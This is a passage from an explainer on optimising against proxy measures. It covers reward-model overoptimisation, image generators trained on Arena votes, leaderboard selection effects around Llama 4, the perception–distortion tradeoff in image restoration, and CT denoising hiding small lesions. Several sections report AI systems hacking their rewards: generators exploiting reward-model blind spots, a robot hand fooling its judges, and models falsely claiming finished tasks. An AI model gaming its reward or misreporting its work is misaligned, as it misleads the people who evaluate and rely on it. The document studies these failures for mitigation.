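| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten candidates provide most of the available gain. Past 147 candidates, the winning answer's reward keeps rising while its quality falls. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation shows that quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The two methods have different fitted values, and reinforcement learning drifted much further for the same improvement, so a safe amount of drift for one is a poor guide to the other.

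Errors that followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality would not produce such a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reward model's failures on unusual outputs. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, so it keeps giving longer answers higher scores even when they are far longer than any it was trained on.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. In these experiments the drift penalty worked like stopping training early, and at any given drift the penalised model was no better than an unpenalised one. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

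The stand-in judge was, by definition, always right, so the curves describe the gap between the training reward and human approval but leave out cases where people approve of something wrong. If a model learns to exploit its judges' mistakes, as the robot hand did, a curve based on those judges' approval could keep rising after the outputs stopped improving.

### What later work changed

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have the same problem, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. Adding a correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

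Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift allowed. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, and no training method can learn from the comparisons which unseen answer is better still. The permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes information, and a looser one invites over-optimisation.

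They tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. For the smallest reward model they trained, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A rule based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. If the improvement is proportional to √(ln M), going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 22%.

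### An image generator trained on millions of votes

Ban and colleagues had about 5 million real votes on pictures, and their experiments show that a generator may gain little from such a reward alone. At each step, the training program took 48 prompts, generated 24 pictures for each, and made the generator more likely to produce pictures that scored above their group's average. Every 30 steps, up to step 150, an AI judge compared the new generator's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts. The team reported the best of the five checkpoints.

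They trained on preference alone with two reward models, their own and the public PickScore, and had two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, assess the results. After training, the image generator FLUX.2-dev won between 42% and 52% of comparisons with its original version. A second generator, Ideogram 4, won only 27% to 40%. During the FLUX.2-dev runs, the reward kept rising, but picture quality soon levelled off and then fell. The pictures gradually became more embellished in generic ways and sometimes left out what the prompt had asked for.

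Replacing votes with a checklist of requested content did not solve the problem either. A generator trained only on the checklist won 37% of the time, and its pictures lost detail. The vote-based and checklist rewards worked much better together, and the team then built a combined objective in five steps.

1. **Score each picture separately on preference, requested content and unwanted additions.** The content checklist averages 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt. If the picture has no cat, the question about the cat's colour automatically counts as a "no".
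2. **Put the scores on a common scale.** The program subtracts the batch average from each score and divides by its standard deviation, so that no score dominates merely because its numbers are larger.
3. **Switch off what doesn't apply.** The penalty for unwanted additions counts only when the prompt leaves no room for them. Someone who asks for a spaceship with "no background" wants none, while someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may welcome some flowers.
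4. **Check for known tricks.** If a detector finds one, the preference score p becomes p − max(p, 0), so a positive score drops to zero and a negative one stays where it is. If no detector fires, p does not change.
5. **Add the three scores with equal weight.**

The team designed the detectors after training a generator on the first three scores and examining 205 of its failures. Garbled text and unwanted photorealism kept appearing, even though the reward already combined preference with other measures. The text detector uses only the generated picture. The photorealism detector compares that picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single picture whether it is too realistic.

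The fourth step is a veto that can cancel a picture's preference score but cannot raise it. For example, a picture with a score of 1.5 loses the 1.5 if it contains a sign full of nonsense letters. For comparison, the team also trained a version that gave pictures a bonus for passing the detectors.

The table gives FLUX.2-dev's win rates against its original version, using the team's own preference model.

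| Reward used in training | Gemini's verdict | GPT-5.4's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with the penalty for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with detectors as a bonus | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the models with no detectors and with the veto | 66.0% | 57.2% |

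The veto clearly beat the bonus, by 63.5% to 52.6%, although the team tried only one weight for the bonus and a smaller one might have done less damage. The veto did no better than leaving the detectors out, but 9% of the veto generator's wins came from clean text, compared with 3% for the generator without the detectors. These two generators failed on different prompts, and averaging their parameters produced the best model.

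The live votes on Arena are consistent with this. FLUX.2-dev started at 1,133 points, reached 1,190 without detectors and 1,202 after the averaging, so most of the 69-point gain came before the detectors were used. The last 12 points are within the margin of error. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, enough to win roughly 53% of contests against its original version.

Only the live votes came from people. AI judges produced all the win rates in the table, and they disagreed by nine points on preference-only training. Gemini was also used to choose which checkpoint to report, which favours its own figures. Each result comes from a single training run. All six researchers work at Arena, which has a commercial interest in its votes being useful. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena sells AI developers evaluations based on its users' feedback,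 and that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

The combined reward (without detectors) produced higher win rates when the reward models were fitted to more votes: 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. One would expect this sort of slow growth from the work of Aouad and colleagues, though they use a different measure from win rate. On this evidence, a team that already has 100,000 votes may gain more from finding out what its reward misses than from collecting several hundred thousand more votes.

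### Flaws that the rewards don't detect

Other reward models have similar gaps. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller generator, Janus-Pro, on several different rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting its faults. Cho-Jui Hsieh, one of the researchers, also worked on the Arena study.

Training on HPS, a reward for human preference, produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on a reward based on an object detector produced plain pictures with the requested object in the middle, and scores for visual appeal fell. Each reward mostly improved measures similar to itself. Combining the two gave steadier gains, but the colours were still unrealistic.

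Training with every reward, including the combination, produced pictures with defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training hadn't discouraged these defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such a defect, and checked which one each reward model scored higher. HPS gave the picture without the defect a higher score 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A model of aesthetic quality did so only 42% of the time, and ImageReward, the best of the eight existing models, did so 68% of the time.

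They then wrote a reward for this one fault. They used about 200 labelled pictures to search automatically for a question wording that would get an existing vision-language model to spot defects. With the wording they found, the model picked the picture without defects 80% of the time. Adding this reward to HPS during training raised the generator's realism score on a standard test from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. If the aesthetic score partly reflects the over-saturated look, the lower score may not mean the pictures are worse.

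The test on pairs takes little work, and a team can run it before training. If a reward model can't distinguish a sound picture from one with a known defect, training on it won't steer the generator away from that defect. The test covers only defects that someone has thought to look for, so people still have to inspect the outputs during training. In the HPS run, which was planned for about 3,000 steps, several measures of quality began to collapse soon after step 1,200. A team that watched only the reward could have missed the best place to stop.

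### When a leaderboard becomes the target

Leaderboard votes can shape a model even if no one trains the model on them. A company that enters several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the one with the highest score is using best-of-n selection, with whole models as the candidates and votes as the reward.

In April 2025 Meta released a chat model called Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high rank on Arena, then called LMArena. The version in second place turned out to be an "experimental" one, different from the model people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It dropped to fifth when the site controlled for style. The standard version, tested separately, came 32nd, although neighbouring models' scores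 often differed very little. Arena rank is also not a measure of general ability, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places the model 15th of 101 on the organisation's capabilities index at the time of its release.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI blamed the uneven quality people had noticed on early technical problems and denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models by then.

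Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the weeks before the release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on the leaderboard. They argue that choosing the best of many scores inflates a ranking even if the versions are equally good, because the top score is probably a lucky one. To demonstrate this, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

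LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but publishing only the highest score favours copies whose scores were raised by noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical copies' scores overstates the model's strength by 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 overstates it by about 21.

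How much this matters depends on how many votes each version gets. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objects that the much larger gains in the paper's simulation, of up to 100 points, depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect of luck is the stronger one.

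Selection also favours versions that really do appeal more to Arena's voters, and fresh votes don't remove that effect. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that if testing helps models to suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest. Whether the extra appeal is worth having depends on what readers use the ranking for. It helps someone who wants a pleasant chat partner, but for a company choosing a model to review contracts, it may come from features the company doesn't need, such as emoticons.

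Singh and colleagues also tested what developers could gain from the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have noticed the improvement. Still, training on one leaderboard's questions can greatly improve a model's score on similar questions without a matching improvement elsewhere.

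The site has since changed its rules. In 2025 LMArena began to mark scores from developers who had tested more than ten versions at once as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. By April 2026 Arena also required developers to confirm in writing that they would release the same model they tested. The first rule reduces the effect of luck and the second prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 substitution, but a developer can still tune the released model to voters' tastes. In October 2026 Arena added a separate ranking for alignment. According to IT之家, it covers whether a model takes unrequested actions, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task.

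## Image restoration: natural appearance against fidelity

A picture generated from a prompt can be good in many ways, but a restored photograph should match the scene that was photographed. Restoration programs enlarge small photographs, sharpen blurred ones and remove noise. Researchers can test them by damaging a good photograph and comparing the restored version with the original. They have also worked out mathematically how much accuracy a program loses by making its results look natural.

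### One small picture, many originals

Suppose a program shrinks a black-and-white picture by replacing every block of 4 by 4 pixels with one pixel of the same average brightness. A block with eight black and eight white pixels becomes one mid-grey pixel, whichever of the 12,870 possible arrangements it had. Blurring loses detail in a similar way, by mixing each pixel with its neighbours.

A program that reverses the shrinking can't determine which arrangement was in the original. As with the thin bright line that might fall on either of two pixels, the blurred answer has the smaller squared error. If black is 0, white is 1 and all the arrangements are equally likely, plain grey has a total squared error of 4, while a sharp arrangement picked at random averages 8. Any sharp result here is a guess, with one chance in 12,870 of being exactly right.

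In real photographs, arrangements of pixels that form edges, bricks or hair are much more common than random speckle. A network that has learned this can estimate the original image more accurately, but several originals usually remain plausible.

### Higher ratings at lower accuracy

SRGAN, the network that Ledig and colleagues trained to fool a second network, was an early success at guessing. It enlarges a photograph by a factor of four in each direction, so it has to produce sixteen pixels for every one it receives. Its loss has two parts:

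loss = difference from the true photograph + 0.001 × (−ln D),

where D is the second network's estimate of the probability that the enlarged picture is a real photograph. In the main version, the difference is between features from an object-recognition network, not between pixels. This part keeps the result near the true photograph, while the other part rewards it for looking real.

The team had 26 people rate pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The table gives the results for a standard set of 100 photographs. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. A higher PSNR means a more accurate image, and a drop of 3 decibels means the squared error has doubled.

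| Method | PSNR | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating each pixel | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| The same kind of network, trained on squared error | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | – | 4.46 |

SRGAN's squared error was about 75% higher than that of the network trained on squared error, and barely lower than the error from repeating pixels, but people rated its images far above those from either method. Ledig and colleagues also compared five versions of the loss on a smaller set of photographs, and every change that raised the rating lowered the PSNR. The most accurate version had a PSNR of 28.49 and a rating of 2.98, while the highest-rated version had a PSNR of 26.02 and a rating of 3.72. The raters were scoring quality, so a convincing brick pattern could get full marks even if the real wall had a different one.

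### Why a better measure does not remove the conflict

Many researchers took results like these as a sign that PSNR was a poor measure, and looked for one that would agree with people. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict exists for any measure of distortion, the average difference between a restored image and the true one. They define perceptual quality by how closely a program's outputs, taken as a collection, resemble the collection of natural images. A distance d is zero if the two collections have identical statistics. The quantity they study is

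P(D) = the smallest d that any program can reach with an average distortion of at most D.

By the theorem, P(D) never rises as D increases. For the usual distances, the curve is also convex, meaning that between any two of its points it lies on or below the straight line joining them.

The curve of distance from natural images against distortion never rises, because a looser limit on distortion still permits every program that met the tighter one. It also sags. If a coin toss decides which of two programs on the curve restores each photograph, the average distortion is halfway between theirs, and the distance from natural images is at most halfway between theirs. The best program at that level of distortion must do at least as well as the coin toss, so the curve cannot bulge above the straight line between the two programs. In practice, the last improvements in either accuracy or natural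 appearance require a large sacrifice of the other.

These two facts would also fit a flat curve, which would mean there was no conflict. The conflict arises because the program with the lowest distortion generally doesn't produce natural images. With squared error, it produces averages. If only exact matches are rewarded, the best program instead returns the single most likely original. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy handwritten digits, in a collection where about 9% of the images were blank. As the noise increased, the program returned more and more blanks. The blanks were all identical while each digit was drawn differently, so a blank was often the most likely original. Each output was a valid image, but the outputs as a whole included far too many blanks.

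They proved a general version of this. If a measure has only one best restoration method, that method may give natural results for a particular set of images and kind of damage, but an arbitrarily small change in either can make the results unnatural. If several methods tie for best, at least one of them produces images that look unnatural as a collection.

A poor program can still improve in both accuracy and natural appearance, because the limit matters only to programs already close to it. Blau and Michaeli plotted an automatic score for natural appearance against each of six distortion measures for 16 image-enlargement programs. On all six plots, no program was both highly accurate and highly natural-looking. The conflict was milder for measures that respond to an image's content than for those that compare pixels.

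### The price in squared error

A program can make restored images look perfectly natural with at most double the lowest possible squared error. It can do this by picking one of the plausible originals at random, weighted by how likely each one is. The sharp guess at the 4-by-4 block had exactly twice the error of plain grey, and SRGAN's loss of 2.4 decibels means a little less than double the error.

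Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact price:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})².

D* is the lowest possible squared error, and P* is the distance between natural images and the outputs of the program that achieves that error. P is the distance a developer is willing to accept, and D(P) is the lowest error possible at that distance. The distance is Wasserstein-2, the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one collection of images into the other.

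The formula follows from splitting the error into two parts. One part, D*, comes from information missing from the damaged image, so no program can avoid it. The other is the average squared difference between a program's output and the least-error output. Since the least-error outputs lie P* away from natural images, a program whose outputs come within P of natural images must differ from the least-error outputs by at least P* − P. Squaring that distance gives the minimum extra error.

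The simplest useful example replaces the image with a single number. The true value comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor adds noise with the same variance, so the reading Y has variance 2.

| Estimate | Variance of the estimates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least error: Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Best natural-looking estimate: Y/√2 | 1 | 0.586 |
| Random draw from the plausible originals | 1 | 1.0 |
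| Random draw that ignores the reading | 1 | 2.0 |

Halving the reading gives the least error, but the estimates cluster too closely around zero, much as a blurred image has too little variation. Their standard deviation is √0.5 = 0.707 instead of 1. For bell curves with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between the standard deviations, so P* = 0.293 and D(0) = 0.5 + 0.293² = 0.586. Dividing the reading by √2 instead of 2 gives the estimates the right standard deviation. Closing only half of the gap in standard deviation would raise the error to 0.521, a quarter of the full increase.

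Making the result look natural adds little error in this example because the reading still contains a faint version of the true value, which the program can stretch. The grey pixel contains no trace of the arrangement it replaced, so any natural-looking result doubles the error. Freirich and colleagues think that most real problems lie between these extremes. If so, many programs that pick at random from the plausible originals could be more accurate without their results looking less natural.

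### How the distance relates to votes

"Perception" in these theorems is a distance between collections of images, and nobody votes on anything. The link to people is a test in which an observer sees one picture, equally likely to be a natural photograph or a program's output, and has to say which it is. Blau and Michaeli use a standard result for the best possible success rate:

success rate = ½ + ½ × TV,

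where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical collections to 1 for collections with nothing in common. At a distance of 0.4, a perfect observer is right 70% of the time. At 0 the observer can only guess.

Human observers miss differences that a perfect observer would notice, so a program can fool them before the distance reaches zero. Their ratings also depend on more than this distance. A program that returned the same beautiful landscape for every input might get excellent ratings, although its outputs would have none of the variety of natural photographs. The theorem therefore applies to people's approval only to the extent that they reward pictures for looking real and can't compare them with the original. SRGAN's ratings suggest that people often judge this way. Blau and Michaeli say it is an open question which distance best matches human perception.

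### When someone has to recognise the content

Restored images are often used for a further task, such as reading a blurred number plate. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, also considered the error rate of a classifier applied to the restored image. They proved that a restoration program cannot, in general, minimise distortion, unnatural appearance and classification errors at once.

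They also showed that restoration can't lower the error rate of the best possible classifier, because processing an image adds no information about the scene. They recommend skipping restoration and training the classifier on damaged images if a team knows how the damage arose. If the team doesn't know, they suggest keeping a classifier trained on clean images and training the restoration program to reduce the classifier's mistakes.

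A sharper picture may well help a person read a number plate, much as it helps a classifier trained on clean images. But a program trained for natural appearance can turn an unreadable smudge into a crisp 3 when the plate had an 8, which gives the reader less reason for doubt than the smudge did.

### Measuring hallucinated detail

The crisp 3 is hallucinated detail, meaning realistic content that the true scene does not support. Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, warn that such errors in a phone's digital zoom could put users off more than blur does. They count as hallucination any content that could not have produced the small input picture. They also count departures from the true photograph, such as feathers on a stone or a distorted face, to the extent that a person would notice something wrong. A slightly different pattern of grass hardly counts.

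GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, received the small picture, the restored one and the true one, and returned a score from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none) with an explanation. Eleven people also rated 276 restored pictures from three programs. GPT-4o's scores differed from the group's average by about as much as an individual rater's did, so it was roughly as good a judge as one more person.

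*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rating with many small questions. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, lists details it detects in the true photograph, from objects and lettering down to colours and textures, and writes a question and a short answer for each. The program then measures the probability that the model assigns to each answer when given the true photograph and when given the restored one. If the answer "brick" has a probability of 0.8 with the true photograph and 0.1 with the restored one, the question contributes ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 2.08 before averaging. These questions detect content that the restoration lost or changed. The program also runs the procedure in reverse, with questions written from the restored picture, to detect content that the restoration added.

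To test the method, 200 people rated hallucination in 540 restored pictures from six programs, with the true photographs alongside. They were told to ignore differences that were only in sharpness or noise. Each picture received about 20 ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the average rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
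| MUSIQ (quality of the restored picture alone) | −0.01 |
| SSIM | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | 0.08 |
| PSNR | 0.16 |
| CLIP features (the best ordinary measure) | 0.28 |
| Asking the model for a rating from 1 to 5 | 0.50 |
| Instructions from *Hallucination Score*, same model | 0.54 |
| VHA | 0.62 |
| VHA+ (a small network trained to imitate VHA) | 0.66 |

Asking questions in only one direction lowered VHA's correlation to 0.52 or 0.47. VHA's settings are among the best for this set of pictures, which slightly inflates its result, but the other settings tested still gave at least 0.59. The comparison with *Hallucination Score* is less informative than it looks, because Ryou and colleagues ran its instructions on a much smaller model than GPT-4o.

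Ordinary measures miss hallucination for different reasons. PSNR measures how much the pixels changed, not what the change means, so turning an 8 into a 3 barely lowers the score. In one of Ryou and colleagues' examples, PSNR gave a higher score to a restoration that had turned a building into a rock formation. LPIPS, the learned distance fitted to people's choices between small patches, responds mainly to local texture. MUSIQ is calculated without the true photograph, so it can't distinguish a correct detail from an invented one. Ren and colleagues found a weak tendency for pictures with higher MUSIQ scores to contain more hallucination. The choice of test pictures may also lower the correlations, since all six programs in the VHA study produce sharp, realistic results, which differ less from one another than blurry and sharp results would.

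A hallucination score would be a poor objective on its own, because a program can score well by leaving the picture blurred. In Ren and colleagues' tests, where higher scores mean less invented detail, simple smooth enlargement scored 4.67 out of 5 and SeeSR, a modern generative program, scored 2.99. When they trained SeeSR to match the true photograph's features, taken from the last layer of a vision network, its hallucination score rose to 4.25 but its MUSIQ quality score fell from 69 to 32. When the reward combined features from several layers with MUSIQ, the hallucination score rose from 2.99 to 3.85 and the MUSIQ score from 69 to 70, while PSNR fell by 0.7 decibels.

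Ryou and colleagues combined VHA+ with MUSIQ in the same way to retrain another program, VOSR. On one test set, its VHA score fell from 1.02 to 0.95 (lower means less hallucination), and quality rose slightly. The VHA score resembles the training objective, so its fall is weak evidence of improvement. However, PSNR, which neither of the added objectives measures, also rose by half a decibel. New ratings from people would be a better test. Both hallucination scores need the true photograph, so developers can use them to compare programs, but the owner of a damaged photograph can't use them to check the result.

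### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Since the right balance depends on the purpose, several recent restoration programs let the user set it. The simplest way is to blend two outputs. Freirich and colleagues proved that, when error is measured as squared error and naturalness by their distance, weighted averages of the least-error output and the best natural-looking one reach every point on the ideal curve. With real programs, blending only approximates that curve. They mixed 12% of the output of EDSR, an accurate program, with 88% of the output of ESRGAN, which produces natural-looking pictures. The blend had almost the same error as a version of SRGAN and looked more natural by their measure.

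Blending requires two programs, usually trained for one kind of damage. In *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025) adjust the balance between fidelity and natural appearance with one diffusion model, a network that makes a picture by removing noise from a random start in many steps. The damaged photograph guides each step, and the model normally adds a little fresh noise as it goes. They multiply this fresh noise by a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the process settles near the average of the plausible originals, and at 1 it picks one of them at random. On blurred photographs of faces, low settings gave faithful but soft results. Higher settings brought out strands of hair and the corners of the eyes, and at 1 the faces looked very natural but small details differed from the originals.

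They use a stricter standard of naturalness than Freirich and colleagues, requiring repeated runs on each damaged photograph to reproduce the whole range of plausible originals. In their bell-curve case, meeting this standard gives twice the minimum error, as with the random draw in the one-number example, which had an error of 1.0. But repeated runs then show which details the photograph doesn't determine, whereas the estimate Y/√2 gives the same answer every time.

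*Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) also needs only one network, but adjusts the direction in which the network moves the picture. The network learns the paths, usually curved, that lead from noise to clean pictures. The program calculates the average direction over a chosen stretch of the path, then moves the picture in a straight line in that direction for the remaining distance. The line leads to the average of the plausible originals if the stretch is very short, and to the end of the path, a natural-looking picture, if the stretch covers the whole path.

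The team proved that this setting follows the ideal curve exactly for normally distributed data that vary equally in every direction. For photographs, the evidence is experimental. On pictures of animals with 90% of the pixels missing, moving from the most accurate setting to the most natural one lowered PSNR from 25.0 to 23.2 and FID, a standard measure of distance from natural images, from 13.5 to 9.1. The control was less predictable when the program had to fill a large missing square, and on some tasks other programs produced more natural-looking images than this one did at its most natural setting. Training took about 10 days on eight processors, compared with 4 days for an ordinary model of the same type.

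Developers can also control pixel fidelity and semantic detail separately. PiSA-SR, which Ryou and colleagues used to make training examples for VHA+, has a setting for each.

Such a control leaves the decision to someone who usually can't see the original. If they set it by eye, they may choose the most convincing picture, which can also be the one with the most invented detail. A program that generates restorations by random sampling could instead show several versions of the same photograph. Any digit that changes between versions is a guess, and one that stays the same is more likely to be right, though the network may be making the same mistake each time.

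## Medical scans that look better

A radiologist reading a CT scan, like the owner of a damaged photograph, has no true picture to compare it with. But later scans, surgery and laboratory tests often show which spots were tumours. Researchers can therefore measure how useful a scan is separately from how good it looks, sometimes using the same radiologists for both.

CT builds cross-sections of the body from X-ray measurements. A lower dose of radiation is safer for the patient but makes the image grainier, which can hide faint spots in the liver. Hospitals have long turned the measurements into images by filtered back projection, a direct calculation, or by iterative reconstruction, which reduces the graininess, or noise, through repeated corrections. A newer method, deep learning reconstruction, uses a neural network to remove the noise. Manufacturers train these networks to reproduce high-quality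 scans, not to match radiologists' preferences. Studies of them therefore test whether a scan's appearance is good evidence of its usefulness, but don't directly test the effects of training on preference.

### Scoring a scan by what someone finds in it

Task-based evaluation scores an image by how well someone performs a real task with it. In a simple version, an observer looks at many images and rates how likely each one is to contain a signal, such as a small tumour. The usual score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the observer rates a random image with the signal higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

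The observer can be a radiologist or a statistical program. The best possible program, called the ideal observer, calculates

P(this image | signal present) / P(this image | signal absent)

and reports a signal when the ratio is high enough. Researchers also use simpler programs, such as the Hotelling observer, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Removing noise can't improve the ideal observer's decisions, just as restoring a photograph can't help the best possible classifier, because the observer could run the same denoising network itself. Denoising can make its decisions worse, because the network may turn two noisy images, one much more likely than the other to contain a tumour, into the same clean image. Radiologists are not ideal observers, though, and may overlook a faint spot among the grain but see it once the grain is gone.

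Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, tested several statistical observers on simulated nuclear medicine scans. Each image had a lumpy background and heavy noise, and half also had a faint blob at a known position. The team trained networks of 3 to 13 layers to recover the noise-free image. Deeper networks scored better on the standard measures. Root-mean-square pixel error fell from 75.4 in the noisy images to 13.1 with 3 layers and 11.5 with 13, and similarity to the noise-free image (SSIM) rose from 0.37 to 0.94 with 3 layers and 0.95 with 13.

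Denoising the images made detection worse. The Hotelling observer and a close approximation of the ideal observer scored lower on the denoised images than on the noisy originals, and their scores fell further as the denoising network got deeper. Two other observers, one designed to imitate human vision, also did worse on the denoised images, but the network's depth made little difference to their scores. Training a network to match image features instead of pixels, an approach similar to LPIPS, did not prevent the loss. This conflict differs from the one in the perception–distortion theorem because the images became less useful for detection even as they became more accurate pixel by pixel.

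Li and colleagues used a simplified network to trace where the information was lost. A version of the Hotelling observer scored an AUC of 0.638 on the noisy images and on the output of every intermediate layer. The AUC dropped only at the last layer, which combines 32 sets of features into a single image. The drop was negligible in a 5-layer network, but in a 15-layer network the AUC fell to 0.616.

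Denoising hurt detection of the small blobs most and of the widest ones hardly at all. Squared error counts every pixel equally, so erasing something that covers only a few pixels adds little to a network's error. Denoising helped in one case, when a weak observer looked at lightly denoised images. The simulation can't show whether a radiologist is more like that observer or the ideal one.

### Cleaner images, the same detection rate

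In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to search for lesions in scans of 44 cancer patients. Each patient was scanned at a standard dose, averaging 14.2 milligrays (mGy), and then at averages of 7.8 and 5.1 mGy (about 54% and 36% of the standard dose), all during the same injection of contrast agent. The researchers reconstructed every scan with both iterative reconstruction and deep learning, and the radiologists searched the images without knowing the dose or the method. A third radiologist had used the standard-dose scans and each patient's earlier and later scans to identify 348 lesions of up to 20 mm. A lesion counted as found if either of the first two radiologists spotted it.

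| Dose and reconstruction | Noise in the liver | Lesions up to 10 mm found | Lesions over 10 mm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, iterative | 11.2 | 79.4% | 90.4% |
| Standard, deep learning | 7.0 | 79.0% | 91.3% |
| Medium, iterative | 13.5 | 55.8% | 80.0% |
| Medium, deep learning | 8.1 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| Low, iterative | 15.4 | 43.8% | 86.1% |
| Low, deep learning | 8.8 | 45.1% | 87.0% |

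On average, deep learning cut noise by 40% and raised the contrast-to-noise ratio by 67%. These are almost the same finding, since cutting noise by 40% while contrast stays the same raises the ratio by 67%. The contrast was between the liver and a back muscle, so neither figure measures how well a lesion stood out. At the standard dose, the radiologists found 83.0% of all lesions with either method.

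The low-dose deep learning images had less noise than the standard-dose iterative ones (8.8 against 11.2), but the radiologists found 105 of the 233 small lesions in the low-dose images, compared with 185 in the standard-dose images. A hospital that chose its dose by how grainy the images looked would have accepted the low dose and missed 80 more lesions.

Simple averaging shows how this can happen. Suppose a program replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. If the noise in each pixel is independent, it falls to a third of its original level. A lesion much wider than the block keeps its contrast, so its centre stands out three times as clearly, but a lesion one pixel wide keeps only a ninth of its contrast and stands out a third as clearly. A noise measurement taken in healthy liver would show the same improvement whatever the size of the lesion. Reconstruction networks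 are far more selective than simple averaging.

Detection of small lesions fell just as steeply with the older method as with deep learning reconstruction as the dose was lowered, and the two methods did about equally well at any given dose. The results therefore don't show that deep learning reconstruction hides lesions. The estimated odds of finding a lesion were 1.11 times as high with deep learning, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.49, so a modest benefit or a small harm remains possible. The danger is that a hospital will lower the dose because the images look clean.

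The size of the loss at lower doses is less certain. The lower-dose scans were taken slightly later, when some of the contrast agent had left the liver, which may have hidden some lesions. Using the standard-dose scans to decide which lesions were real may also have favoured the standard dose. Neither problem affects the comparison between methods at the same dose.

### When the same readers rate and search

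Njølstad and colleagues measured noise but didn't ask the radiologists which images they liked. Other evidence suggests the preference for smoother images can be very strong. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* (2025), one reader scored the smoothest deep learning images higher than images made with iterative reconstruction in 93% of 98 cases, and a second reader did so in 95%.

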